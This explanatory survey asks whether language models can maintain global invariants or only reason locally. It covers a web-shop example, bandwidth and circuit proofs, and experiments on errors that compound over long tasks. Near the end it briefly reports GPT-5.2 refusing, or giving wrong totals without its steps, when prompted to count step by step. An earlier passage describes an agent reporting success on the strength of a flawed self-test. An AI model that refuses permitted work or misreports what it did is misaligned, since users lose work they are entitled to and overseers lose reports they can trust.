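# Whether language models can maintain global system invariants or reason only locally

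## What a global invariant is, and three answers to the question

A global invariant is a fact about a whole system that must stay true after every change. In bookkeeping, debits must equal credits after every entry. In a large program, certain parts must never depend on certain others. The people who maintain such systems remember these facts or write tests for them, because a change that looks right in one place can break a distant part of the system.

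Language models, neural networks that continue a given text, now make many such changes, and programmers hand whole projects to software built on them. Researchers disagree about whether the models take account of the whole system when they change part of it, or only of what is near that part. They also disagree about whether maintaining invariants requires additional components, such as a memory, a planner or a checker. Later sections present the evidence, which ranges from mathematical proofs to observations of working projects and depends on a few definitions.

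### Invariants and global properties

An invariant is a statement about a system that is true at the start and must stay true after every change. *Loop invariants* (Furia, Meyer and Velder, 2012), a study of the invariants behind 21 standard algorithms, splits this into two conditions. "Initiation" means that the program's set-up makes the statement true, and "consecution" means that any step that begins with the statement true also ends with it true. Together, these conditions ensure that the statement holds after any number of steps.

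*Programming Really Is Simple Mathematics* (2025) gives the preserving condition in set notation. Let I be the set of states in which the statement holds, and Pre the set of states from which a program may start. Then I is an invariant of the program if post(I ∩ Pre) ⊆ I, which means that every result the program can produce from a permitted state in I is also in I. The statement may be false partway through a step. For example, a bank transfer takes money out of one account before putting it into another, and the total only has to be right once the transfer has finished.

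A global property of a system is one you cannot check by looking at a single part, because it depends on how the parts combine. Only some invariants are global.

### A worked example: the web shop

An example is a small web shop whose code consists of a few dozen files. The files form units of code called modules, which handle web pages, orders, discounts, stock, billing and the database. One module uses another by "importing" it. The shop has three rules.

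1. The database rule: only the database module may import the database library.
2. The billing rule: the web pages must not depend on the billing module through any chain of imports.
3. The stock rule: units in stock plus units on order equal units received. ("On order" means that the units belong to a customer's order, whether or not the parcel has left.)

The database rule is an invariant but not a global property, because anyone can check it one file at a time by reading the import lines at the top. Programmers enforce rules like this with tools such as Import Linter, which checks the structure of Python programs. Import Linter's *Protected modules* describes a contract that lets only modules on an approved list import a given module directly.

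The billing rule is harder to check. Suppose the checkout page imports the orders module, which imports the discounts module. Someone then imports billing into the discounts module to look up whether a customer pays on time. The checkout page now depends on billing, even though nobody has edited the page and the discounts file mentions no web page. This dependency is visible only in a map of all the imports. For this case, Import Linter's *Contract types* describes a "forbidden" contract, which follows indirect imports as well as direct ones.

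The stock rule is about the shop's data, but the code has to maintain it. The shop has received 100 units, of which 70 are in stock and 30 are in customers' orders. A developer, human or machine, gets a request for a "cancel order" button and writes a function that deletes the order, refunds the customer and sends an e-mail. A customer then cancels an order for 5 units.

| | In stock | On order | Sum | Received |
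|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the cancellation | 70 | 30 | 100 | 100 |
| The function removes the order but does not restock | 70 | 25 | 95 | 100 |
| The function removes the order and restocks | 75 | 25 | 100 | 100 |

The button appears to work because the order disappears and the customer gets the money back, but five units are now missing from the stock records. The mistake is easy to make because cancelling and restocking are separate acts. In *Canceling orders*, instructions from the e-commerce company Shopify, restocking is an optional box on the cancellation form. Shopify's software also has a rule similar to the stock rule. *Inventory states* defines the units on hand as the sum of committed, unavailable and available units, and gives the example of a jam seller whose 6, 10 and 4 jars make 20.

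A developer who has the stock rule in mind can catch the fault from the cancel function alone, since the function takes 5 from one term of the sum and adds nothing to the other. Invariants are useful in practice because they let a developer check a property of the whole system one step at a time. The billing rule can be checked locally too, but someone first has to think of a way to label the modules. If the team labels every module that the pages may safely rely on, leaves billing unlabelled, and lets labelled modules import only other labelled modules, then each file can be checked alone.

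### Local reasoning, opportunistic reasoning and four abilities

Local reasoning means choosing the next step from nearby information (the open file, the last message, the current request) without checking how that step affects the whole system. A model reasons locally if it writes the cancel function using only the request and the orders file.

Opportunistic reasoning means using whatever cue is enough for the current step, so a model respects global facts only when a cue brings them up. Suppose the orders file already has a function for returned goods that adds units back to stock. The model copies that pattern and so preserves the stock rule. Without that function, the same model might forget to restock. An observer can therefore infer little from a single success about how the model reached it, and has to remove the cue and test the model again to find out.

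"Maintaining an invariant" also covers four abilities, and a model can have some without the others. One is finding an invariant that nobody has written down, such as discovering from code or data that stock and orders always add up to receipts. Furia and colleagues note that people have traditionally done this task.

Stating an invariant means writing it precisely enough for a person or a program to check. A statement can be true and still be too weak to reveal an error. "Units in stock are never negative and never exceed units received" holds both before the faulty cancellation (70 is at most 100) and after it. Furia and colleagues call this kind of condition a bounding invariant because it only keeps the system within general limits. During a cancellation, the stock rule itself is what they call a conservation invariant, which requires a quantity to keep its value.

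Keeping an invariant means making a change that leaves it true. People often do this without stating the invariant. Furia and colleagues remark that programmers who have never learned the notion still rely on some intuitive understanding of it. Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, start from the reverse case, in which a language model may explain a concept correctly and then fail to apply it. They describe this as a failure to lift local information to global understanding.

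Noticing that an invariant is broken comes last, after the damage is done. A developer might notice by reading 95 where the value should be 100, or by rereading the cancel function and seeing that a line is missing. A test of one of these four abilities is weak evidence about the others.

### How a model produces text, and what an agent adds

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that processes text as tokens, chunks often shorter than a word. *Localising Errors in Language Model Inference* (Boman, 2026) describes text generation as a loop. Software first splits the input into tokens. The network then scores every token in its vocabulary, a selection rule picks one, and the program appends it to the text. The network runs again on the longer text. Within each run, each position in the text draws on information from earlier positions through a mechanism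 called attention.

The context window is the text a model can take into account at one time. *On the Notion that Language Models Reason* (2025) formally describes a model with a window of L tokens as a function from at most L tokens to a probability for each possible next token. This makes the model a Markov chain of order L, a process whose next step depends only on the last L tokens. The limit alone does not make a model a local reasoner, because the formula allows the next token to depend on all the shop's files if they fit into the window. The formula does not show whether a trained model uses them all.

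Chain of thought is intermediate text that a model writes before its answer. A model might write "stock 70, on order 25, total 95, should be 100", and it can then use that line to generate every later token. Boman stresses that the gain comes from appending these tokens to the text that later runs depend on. He adds that this text may be wrong and that later computation may ignore it.

An agent is a language model that runs in a loop, where it acts through tools, sees the results and acts again. In the web shop, it would open files, edit them, run the tests and read the output. The harness is the ordinary software that runs this loop, supplies the model's tools and manages its context. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what the model sees, where the system stores its state, when validation runs and when the work may stop.

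So an agent can miss the stock rule for reasons that have little to do with how well the network reasons. It may never open the file that contains the rule. Or it may open the file early and lose the text later, when a long task overruns the context window and the harness has to summarise or discard text. *Scaling Managed Agents*, an engineering post by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, points out that it is hard to know in advance which tokens future turns will need. Anthropic's design therefore keeps a complete log of the session outside the window, and the agent can fetch earlier events from it.

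### Three answers

Some researchers hold that the architecture of language models limits them to local reasoning, so they need added structure. *Lost in Transmission* (Schnabel, Tomlinson and colleagues, 2025) defines global problems as those that require integrating information from across the entire input. One example is reachability, which asks whether a path leads from one point of a network to another. The billing rule is a reachability problem. To solve it, a transformer has to use attention to carry information about early tokens to the position that produces the answer. Schnabel and colleagues conjecture that attention can carry only a small amount of information accurately, a limit they call the model's effective bandwidth. They make a large exception for chain of thought, which can break a global problem into steps that each need little information.

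Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, ask whether agents can plan over long horizons or "only reason locally about the next step", and they attribute the failure to how agents choose actions. They model step-by-step reasoning as a greedy policy, in which the agent scores the actions available in each state by how good they look from there and takes the best. Such an agent deletes the order because deleting it looks like progress. They conclude that better local reasoning will not be enough, and that an agent needs three explicit mechanisms: simulating what follows from an action, using the value of the outcome to update its estimate of the earlier choice, and committing only to the next action before planning again. Their premise is open to dispute, because a model that writes "if I delete this row, the total falls to 95" has looked ahead within its chain of thought,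 and the greedy description fits it poorly.

*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) takes the related view that models only simulate modular reasoning, and that the simulation degrades when they have to maintain the global state of an argument. *Large Language Model Reasoning Failures*, a survey by Song, Han and Goodman (2026), separates "fundamental" failures, which are intrinsic to the architecture, from weaknesses in particular fields and instability under small changes of wording. The causes it lists include attention that disperses over complex tasks and training that rewards predicting the next token. Boman cautions that a model's failure at a task does not prove that its architecture rules out success, and that a proof that transformers could do something does not establish that any trained model has learned to do it.

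Another group thinks that models can reason globally but make errors that accumulate over many steps. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) distinguish planning (choosing and ordering the steps) from execution (carrying them out). They argue that when a model fails a simple task only because the task is long, it has failed at execution, and that critics have mistaken this for an inability to reason.

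If a model gets each step right with probability p, it completes t steps without a mistake with probability p^t. Its horizon, the number of dependent steps it completes at a stated success rate s, is then about ln(s)/ln(p). At a success rate of one half, a model that is right 99% of the time has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that is right 99.9% of the time has a horizon of 693. A gain of less than one percentage point multiplies the horizon by ten. Sinha and colleagues use this formula only for illustration, since it assumes that errors are independent, equally likely at every step and never corrected. On their view, the faulty cancel function is one mistake among hundreds of correct edits, and the remedy is a model that makes mistakes less often.

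The remaining answer is that models know enough but lack a dependable check on their own work. In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) asks whether a model leaves an error uncorrected "because it cannot, or because it does not". If the model lacks the knowledge, only a more capable model will help, but if it has the knowledge and fails to activate it, better training signals or a prompt at the right moment might be enough. Cuadron and Gupta (2026) apply the idea to programming in *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)*, describing coding agents as "only as reliable as the checks they can reach".

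*Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?* (2026) attributes agents' weakness to trouble detecting errors and recovering from them, rather than to a failure to run checks. An agent might well test the cancel button, confirm that the order is gone, and report success because its test leaves out the same thing as its code.

These answers can all be partly true, and the 95 units don't distinguish between them, but they differ in what should help. If bandwidth is the limit, a model should struggle with complicated import dependencies even when the task is short and every file fits in the context window, unless it can trace the dependencies in writing. If errors accumulate, a model should get even easy steps wrong once there are enough of them. If the check is missing, telling the model only that something is wrong should often be enough for it to find the missing line.

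### Structure inside the network and structure around it

Added structure means any memory, planning or verification component added to a plain model that reads and writes text. Chain of thought does not count, since a plain model produces it. The component can be in either of two places, and arguments about what models "need" often fail to distinguish between them.

Designers can change the architecture inside the network, for instance by adding a memory that persists from one run to the next. Schnabel and colleagues mention hybrid architectures as one way to ease the bandwidth limit. They also mention tool-calling, which is a change around the network because the model stays the same while other software handles part of the problem. For the billing rule, an agent could run Import Linter and read the result. Import Linter would then be an external checker, meaning a test suite, solver, proof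 checker or rule checker whose result does not depend on the model's judgment.

Most of the structure in current agents is in the harness. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of harness components, describes a practical agent as a model operating inside a harness. It warns that adding modules one at a time improves local capability but does not provide the coordination an agent needs. One Anthropic harness for building whole applications divides the work among a planner that expands a short request into a specification, a generator that writes the code, and an evaluator that clicks through the running program and reports faults. The evaluator is separate from the agent whose work it judges, but it is also a language model, so it does not count as an external checker.

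The location affects what a success or failure means. Suppose an agent keeps the stock rule only because its harness recomputes the sum after every edit and rejects any change that yields 95. The whole system then maintains the invariant, but the network may still be reasoning locally. This answers whether the shop can rely on the agent, but shows little about what transformers can do. Anthropic's engineers write that every part of a harness encodes an assumption about what the model cannot do alone, and that these assumptions become outdated as models improve. The engineers therefore remove components one at a time to find out which ones still matter.

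## What has been proved about transformers and global problems

The mathematical results concern the network without a harness or tools. Some prove limits on how much information attention can carry, others on what training can teach a network, and others on how much computation a network can do for each token. All of them describe a simplified transformer, so they apply to real models only as far as the simplification fits.

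### How much information has to cross

Schnabel and colleagues express their bandwidth conjecture as a mathematical model, the bounded attention prefix oracle (BAPO). A BAPO computes the answer to a question about an n-token input in four steps.

1. Cut the input after some token k. The part before the cut is the prefix and the rest is the suffix.
2. A function f reads only the prefix and writes a summary of a bits. It has no access to the suffix, because each position in a transformer draws only on earlier positions.
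3. A function g, which has access to the whole suffix, examines the prefix tokens one at a time and selects some of them. At most b of the selected tokens get across the cut.
4. A function h receives the summary, the selected tokens and the suffix, and gives the answer.

The answer must be right for every input and every cut, and if g selects more than b tokens, it must be right whichever b of them arrive. In symbols, h(f(x₁…xₖ), G, xₖ₊₁…xₙ, k) = p(x₁…xₙ), where p is the correct answer and G is the set of tokens that arrive. A problem is BAPO-easy if some fixed a and b are enough for inputs of any length, and BAPO-hard otherwise. Because f, g and h can be any functions, a hard problem is hard only because too much information has to cross the cut.

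| Problem | Question | Bandwidth (bits a, tokens b) |
|---|---|---|
| INDEX | Which bit stands at position i? | (0, 1) is enough |
| EQUALITY | Are two strings of bits identical? | (1, 1) is enough |
| Regular language | Does a machine with Q states accept this text? | (log₂ Q, rounded up, 0) is enough |
| MAJORITY | Are there more ones than zeros? | a must grow like log n, even if b grows almost as fast as n |
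| REACHABILITY | Does a path lead from node s to node t? | No fixed a and b are enough |

EQUALITY is easy because a single mismatch is enough to show that the answer is no, and attention can fetch that mismatch. A regular language is a set of texts that a machine with a fixed number of states can recognise in one left-to-right pass, so the summary only has to record the machine's current state. For REACHABILITY in a network with m connections, one version of the theorem rules out any BAPO in which a grows more slowly than m^(1/3) · log m and b grows more slowly than m^(1/3).

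The hardness proofs use the pigeonhole principle: if there are more pigeons than holes, at least two pigeons share a hole. In MAJORITY, if the prefix and suffix have 100 bits each and the summary has 3 bits, there are 101 possible counts of ones in the prefix but only 8 possible summaries, so some prefixes with different counts must share a summary. If prefixes with 40 and 47 ones share one, adding a suffix with 60 ones gives totals of 100 and 107 out of 200, and only the second is a majority. The function h receives the same summary and suffix in both cases, so it gives the same answer and is wrong in one of them.

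Attention could still expose the difference by fetching a token on which the two prefixes disagree. Schnabel and colleagues therefore build prefixes that agree on enough of the tokens g would select that the b tokens fetched can be identical. For REACHABILITY, the prefix lists all the connections and the suffix contains only the two endpoints. The proof rewires a set of parallel paths at one point. Ten paths allow 10! = 3,628,800 wirings, so a summary needs 22 bits to distinguish them all.

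The web shop's rules illustrate the difference. If a prompt lists every import and then asks about a rule, the database rule is a local lookup like INDEX, because one forbidden import line is enough to break it, while the billing rule is REACHABILITY. To check the stock rule against a log of deliveries, orders and cancellations, the network has to keep a running count, as in MAJORITY.

The wording of the question also affects how hard it is. If every log entry shows how it changes both sides of the stock equation, then "does any single entry upset the balance?" is easy to answer, because the invariant reduces a global check to a search for one bad entry. The billing rule can be checked just as easily in the same way, provided that every import line carries the module labels described earlier.

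None of this proves that real models have a small, fixed bandwidth. Schnabel and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a smaller version of each, using 100 random instances of every problem at sizes from 6 to 200, without chain of thought. Most models stayed accurate on the easy problems at every size. On MAJORITY, REACHABILITY and a triplet problem (whether two numbers in a list sum to zero with the last one), accuracy fell quickly, and at size 200 no model did better than guessing. The models could find the one negative hotel review in a collection, but had trouble telling whether most reviews were positive and which of two starting values a Python variable held after a chain of assignments.

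These results fit the bandwidth conjecture but don't establish it. The models also did poorly on one BAPO-easy problem, which asks whether two bit strings both have a 1 in the same position. Schnabel and colleagues suspect that the models had trouble with positions on this problem, and they say they do not know what causes the bandwidth limit.

### What chain of thought changes, and what it costs

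In theory, chain of thought removes the limit. Schnabel and colleagues prove that a BAPO that can write intermediate tokens can solve any decidable problem (any problem that some program always answers correctly) with a = 2 and b = 3. Their proof simulates a Turing machine, a mathematical model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape one cell at a time. After each step, the BAPO writes out the whole tape again and marks the cell that the machine is reading. One step changes the tape only near the mark, so each new token depends on at most three earlier tokens and a two-bit summary. The construction fixes the length of the tape in advance, so longer inputs need a different BAPO, though not a higher bandwidth.

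Copying the tape at every step can take an impractical number of tokens. When Schnabel and colleagues allowed the models about 250 words of chain of thought, accuracy rose modestly, and only on smaller inputs. OpenAI's o3 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, which reason at length before they answer, performed very well on the hard problems, but they used thousands of tokens, sometimes more than 10,000.

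In *Reasoning About Reasoning*, Tomlinson, Schnabel and colleagues (2026) prove that, at constant bandwidth, the number of reasoning tokens must grow at least in proportion to the length of the input for MAJORITY and the triplet problem, and to the number of connections for REACHABILITY. The proof again uses two inputs with opposite answers, but now the BAPO must receive identical information at every step of its reasoning, so that it writes the same chain of thought for both and reaches the same answer. Hiding the difference between the inputs uses up part of the input at each step, so the construction works when the chain is short enough.

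The paper's best methods come close to these limits. MAJORITY takes about n log n tokens, the triplet problem about n, and REACHABILITY about the square of the number of nodes. For the billing rule, the number of tokens needed to check in writing therefore grows at least as fast as the list of imports, unless the model hands the search to a tool. Some BAPO-hard problems need far fewer tokens. If every item points to exactly one other, following a chain of k pointers takes only k tokens, however long the list is.

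Tomlinson and colleagues also tested newer models on inputs of size 5 to 101. With reasoning off, GPT-5.2 soon fell to chance accuracy as inputs grew, much as the older models had. With reasoning on, even at the lowest setting, it was almost always right, and its token use grew roughly linearly with input size. Gemini 2.5 Pro used 8,000 to 9,000 tokens on MAJORITY and the triplet problem at size 101, but got only about three quarters of the larger MAJORITY instances right.

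GPT-5.2 solved these global problems with chain of thought alone, which is strong evidence against the view that language models can only reason locally. The experiments also support the bandwidth conjecture, which predicts that writing out steps is what lets models solve such problems.

### A limit on what training can teach

Training may never find the weights that would let a network solve a problem, even when such weights exist. Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2024) study this obstacle, which they call the globality barrier, in *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* They define a task's globality degree as the smallest number of input tokens that, together with the number of times each token occurs, give any usable information about the answer. Formally, it is the smallest k for which some set S of k positions has mutual information I(X[S], P̂; Y) of at least 1/n^c for a constant c, where X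 is the input, P̂ the token counts and Y the answer.

Abbe and colleagues' main example is the cycle task. The input lists the connections among 2n nodes, which form either one ring of 2n nodes or two separate rings of n, and the task is to determine whether two marked nodes are connected. Any n − 1 connections look the same in both cases, so a network must use at least n of them to do better than guessing. They trained transformers of 10, 25 and 85 million parameters on this task. The amount of training needed grew roughly exponentially with n, and the smallest model failed from n = 7 up within 100,000 training steps of 512 new examples each.

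One conjecture is that a transformer that starts from random weights can efficiently learn to do even slightly better than chance on a task only if the task's globality degree stays constant as inputs grow. A proof exists for a variant of the cycle task with three rings, under technical assumptions about the starting weights and the training method. For other tasks, experiments support the conjecture, but it has not been proved.

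On ordinary random networks of 24 nodes and 24 connections, a transformer exceeded 80% accuracy after about 2,000 training steps. Further tests suggested that it had learned a shortcut based on how many connections each node has. This is opportunistic reasoning, like judging whether the billing rule holds by counting a module's imports.

Intermediate text, which Abbe and colleagues call a scratchpad, helps only with certain kinds of training. The barrier remains if training corrects only the final answer and leaves the network to work out the intermediate text, which they prove for the same three-ring task. If the training examples show suitable intermediate steps, the barrier disappears. For the cycle task, these steps follow the ring from one marked node until they reach the other or return to the start. Each step depends on only about three tokens, and the network learns it easily.

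A network trained in this way on paths of 6 steps still failed on paths of 12. Abbe and colleagues got a network to handle the longer paths with an inductive scratchpad, in which the network computes each state from the question and the previous state alone: s[k] = g(Q, s[k−1]). In the cycle task, the state is the current node. The attention mechanism masks all older states, and the positions are renumbered as if the last state were the only one, so the network learns one rule that applies at both step 6 and step 12. With the same method, networks trained to find the parity of up to 30 bits (whether the number of ones is odd or even) generalised to 50 or 55 bits. When the task was adding numbers, one version generalised from 10 digits to 18.

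An invariant proof has the same form. The inductive scratchpad also adds a little structure, because something other than the model's own writing has to remove the old states. It is unclear how much the barrier affects commercial models, because they do not start each task from random weights and their training text contains many worked solutions that can serve as examples of intermediate steps.

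### Circuit limits and recurrence

State tracking means working out the state of a system from a series of updates, such as the stock level after a day of orders. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can perform only a fixed number of sequential steps before it produces a token, however long the input is. Complexity theorists describe this kind of limit with TC⁰, the class of problems that circuits of constant depth and moderate size can solve using threshold gates, which switch on when enough of their inputs are on. Transformers without chain of thought can solve only problems in TC⁰.

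A standard test is the S₅ word problem, which is to find the final order of five objects after a long series of rearrangements. It is among the hardest problems in NC¹, a class that contains TC⁰ and whose circuits may grow slowly deeper as the input gets longer. According to *M²RNN* (2026), tracking chess moves or evaluating programs is at least as hard. If TC⁰ and NC¹ are different, which nobody has proved, a transformer that answers without intermediate text cannot solve such problems at every length. *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs* (2026) describes proving strong lower bounds for general TC⁰ circuits as a central open problem.

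Some state tracking is easier than this. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* (2026) sorts state tracking into four levels by the kind of assignment in a program.

| Level | Example | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Write once | let x = 4 | The value never changes |
| Overwrite | x = 4, later x = 2 | Only the last value counts |
| Self-reference | x = x + 5 | The new value depends on the old one |
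| Reference | swap x and y | Values move between variables |

Restocking 5 units after a cancellation is a self-referential update. Whether a transformer can express such updates depends on its numerical precision. With fixed precision and ordinary attention, it can handle write-once problems and, in the usual analysis, nothing harder. An idealised transformer whose precision grows with the logarithm of the input length can handle problems up to and including self-referential ones, and nothing harder if TC⁰ ≠ NC¹.

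These results and the BAPO results rank problems differently. MAJORITY needs only one threshold gate, yet it is BAPO-hard. Tracking a shuffle of five objects is BAPO-easy because a 7-bit summary can record any of the 120 possible orders, but the problem probably lies outside TC⁰. The BAPO model limits communication and allows unlimited computation on either side of the cut, while the circuit results concern limits on sequential computation. A real model can run into either limit, and proving that it avoids one does not show that it avoids the other.

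Recurrence addresses the circuit limit because a recurrent network updates an internal state with every token, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), so the number of consecutive computations grows with the length of the text. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) argues that arbitrary state updates require recurrence, but that recurrence alone is not enough. For example, running the same layers several times for each token makes a transformer more expressive, but the number of layers still limits how far it can carry a state forward.

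What a recurrent network can track also depends on how it updates its state. *Olmo Hybrid* (2026) explains that early linear recurrent networks such as S4 and Mamba are limited to TC⁰, just as transformers are. Newer designs such as DeltaNet and RWKV-7 use updates that can mix parts of the state and depend on the current token, and some of them can track any system with finitely many states. However, they are worse than transformers at recall, because a state of fixed size cannot hold everything in a long text. Recurrence should therefore help more with the stock rule, which needs a few running totals, than with the billing rule, which needs the whole map of imports.

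Hybrid networks combine recurrent layers with attention. *Comparing Transformers and Hybrid Models at the Token Level* (2026) describes a task that suits them. The recurrent layers track a pointer through a series of changes, and attention then retrieves the value it points to.

### What the proofs leave open

A hardness proof needs only one input of each size on which the network fails. The MAJORITY proof uses lists that are almost tied, but a network can often judge a lopsided list from a sample. Import maps in real projects are not adversarial either. Their modules tend to have informative names and a layered order, so a model may judge most dependencies correctly without solving REACHABILITY in general. The theorems do not show how often a model encounters hard cases in real projects.

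The results also depend on details of the idealised models. Tomlinson and colleagues found that the original BAPO can solve any yes-or-no problem, including ones that no computer can solve, if it first writes out a second copy of the input. At least one side of any cut then contains the complete input, and the functions there have unlimited power. They closed this loophole by requiring that a BAPO of the same bandwidth can also compute the summary. Their lower bounds hold with or without this requirement.

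Rounding can matter just as much. *Provably Shorter Scratchpads in Hybrid DeltaNet-Attention Decoders* (2026) reports a proof that linear recurrent networks cannot solve parity if their updates can only keep or shrink parts of the state, not reverse them. *A Fine-Grained Hierarchy and Benchmark for State Tracking in Language Models* constructs a network of this kind that tells even lengths from odd ones by exploiting the rounding of stored numbers, which the earlier proof left out.

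The largest gap is between what a network can express and what it learns. The same paper introduces StateBench, a benchmark with problems at all four levels. Networks with 275 million parameters were trained on sequences of 8 to 256 assignments and tested on up to 64,000. Transformers can in theory solve write-once problems at any length, but the trained ones failed on longer sequences, the best of them at about ten times the training length. Recurrent networks with the more flexible updates generalised perfectly on the three easier levels. On the hardest level they too worked only up to about ten times the training length, although they can provably express a solution for every length.

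Much larger models show a similar pattern. Gemini 3.8 Flash, Claude Opus 5.5 and two GPT-6 models did well on the two easier levels of StateBench, but fell to chance on the two harder ones when inputs reached 10,000 to 64,000 tokens. Circuit limits alone cannot explain this, because chain of thought removes them in principle. Small errors that add up over thousands of updates would produce the same decline. Problems like those in the harder levels also occur in practice. In a set of short Python functions, the researchers found many in which a change at almost any step could alter the final result, a property associated with self-referential updates and swaps.

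A model may also fail to use a method it has. Tomlinson and colleagues switched off GPT-5.2's internal reasoning and told it to count the ones in a list step by step in its answer. It often refused, or gave a wrong total without showing the steps. With internal reasoning on, it solved the same problem almost perfectly, probably by counting. They conclude that a model may not work through a problem step by step even when the steps are easy and the prompt spells them out.

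## Experiments on long chains of simple steps

A model can fail at a long task even when it can do each step on its own. It may not understand the task as a whole, or it may occasionally make a small mistake, and a long task gives it more chances to make one. To tell these causes apart, researchers give a model the complete plan and all the facts it needs, then make the task longer.

### How small errors add up

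The horizon formula introduced earlier comes from setting p^H, the probability of getting H steps in a row right, equal to the target success rate s and taking logarithms:

H = ln(s) / ln(p).

| Accuracy per step (p) | Horizon at 50% success | Horizon at 95% success |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 steps | 5 steps |
| 99.9% | 693 steps | 51 steps |
| 99.99% | 6,931 steps | 513 steps |

When p is close to 1, ln(p) is about −(1 − p), so halving the error rate doubles the horizon. Sinha and colleagues conclude that tests of short tasks can make progress look slower than it is, because such gains barely change the scores. The table also shows that the horizon is much shorter when the required success rate is higher. A model with a 50% chance of finishing 69 steps has a 95% chance of finishing only 5.

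Experiments have cast doubt on two of the formula's assumptions, that accuracy stays constant and that models never correct themselves.

### Keeping a running total

Sinha and colleagues designed a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns common five-letter words whole numbers from −99 to 99. In each turn, the model receives one or more words, looks up their numbers, adds them to a running total and reports the new total. As with the stock count in the web shop, each step is a simple addition, but one mistake makes every later total wrong.

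In the first experiment, models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, received one word per turn and had to answer without a chain of thought. All but the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of completing 15 turns without an error. Larger models went much longer without an error than smaller ones, although the task required no additional knowledge. Taking a majority vote over many answers from a smaller model did not improve results as much as using a larger model.

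The models got worse at the step itself as the task went on, so a constant error rate does not explain these results. Sinha and colleagues also measured how often a model correctly added the new number to its previous total, whether or not that total was right, and found that this accuracy fell.

### Self-conditioning

One possible cause is that the text grows with every turn, and models tend to do worse on longer inputs. Another is that a model's earlier mistakes stay in the text and lead it to make more, which Sinha and colleagues call self-conditioning.

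To separate the effect of length from the effect of earlier errors, the researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history they had written, in which they controlled the share of wrong answers. If that history contains no errors, any drop in accuracy between turn 1 and turn 100 must come from length. If accuracy at turn 100 falls further as the share of wrong answers rises, the errors cause the additional drop, since the length has not changed.

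Both effects appeared. Larger models lost less accuracy as the chain grew longer, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct. But even these became less accurate as the share of wrong answers in the history increased. Sinha and colleagues suggest that this comes from training models to predict the most likely continuation of a text. After a series of wrong answers, another wrong answer is a likely continuation.

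The effect did not appear in reasoning models, which developers train, by rewarding successful answers, to write a long chain of thought before they reply. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were about equally accurate at turn 100 whether the history was entirely right or entirely wrong. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern. The software also removes the chain of thought from earlier turns, which may have helped by making the model work out each turn afresh. Prompting an ordinary model to write out its steps did not remove the effect.

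Deleting old turns helped ordinary models too. This suits a running total because the model needs only the latest total, but a coding agent that deletes old text may lose the stock rule with it. Telling models to recheck the total at every turn worked less well. It helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes in the recheck, which is also a chain of steps.

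Self-conditioning may also occur in more realistic tasks. Sinha and colleagues read annotated records of failed agent runs from three benchmarks and estimated that 20%, 33% and 48% of the failures resembled it. In one such failure, an agent kept rewording a shopping search and paging through irrelevant results. This evidence is weaker than the controlled experiment, because an agent can repeat itself for other reasons.

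### How far models get in one reply

Sinha and colleagues also gave models a whole list of words at once and found the longest list each model could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 could not handle more than about six words. Reasoning models handled much longer lists. The last column below shows how often each model made an uncorrected error, estimated with the horizon formula.

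| Model | Words added at 80% success | Implied rate of uncorrected errors |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 steps |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 steps |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 steps |

In principle, a transformer could learn to add a list in parallel, without writing out any steps. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with chains of 2 × 2 matrix multiplications, which probably lie outside TC⁰. Without a chain of thought, the models could not multiply even two matrices. With reasoning, they again managed much longer chains.

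These experiments show that failure on a long task is not in itself evidence that a model cannot reason. They are weaker evidence on whether a model takes account of a whole system, because the prompt names every number that belongs in the total. A developer who writes the cancel function, by contrast, has to realise without being told that a cancellation affects the stock. Sinha and colleagues regard success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for success on long real-world tasks. Benchmarks of coding agents test whether errors compound in the same way on such tasks.

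### The claim of a fixed horizon

Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026) argue in *The Deterministic Horizon* that there is a limit more reasoning cannot overcome. In their experiments, models' accuracy fell below 50% on tasks of 19 to 31 steps. They think this happens because attention spreads over more text as the chain of thought grows, and so retrieves the current state less reliably.

They replace the constant error rate with one that rises at every step, ε(d) = ε₀ + γd/L. Here ε₀ is the basic error rate, d is the number of the step, γ is the rate at which attention decays, and L is the number of steps over which attention remains usable. The probability of getting m steps right is the product of the terms 1 − ε(i). Since 1 − x is never more than e^(−x), this gives their theorem:

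P(no error in m steps) ≤ exp(−mε₀ − γm(m + 1)/(2L)).

For GPT-4o, they estimate ε₀ at 0.02 and γ/L at 0.001. This gives a horizon of about 22 steps at 50% success, compared with 35 if the error rate stayed at 0.02. At 95% success, the horizon is 2.4 steps.

The theorem assumes that errors become more frequent, so evidence for that assumption has to come from measurements. A rising error rate fit GPT-4o's results better than a constant one. The link to attention is less certain. Guo and colleagues found that attention spread more widely with each step in several open models, but they calculate that this accounts for only about 11% of the rise in errors. The rest would have to come from a quantity they did not measure. They also estimate that a single attention layer of a large model could carry about 18,000 bits, while their hardest puzzle needs about 44, so total capacity is not the limit.

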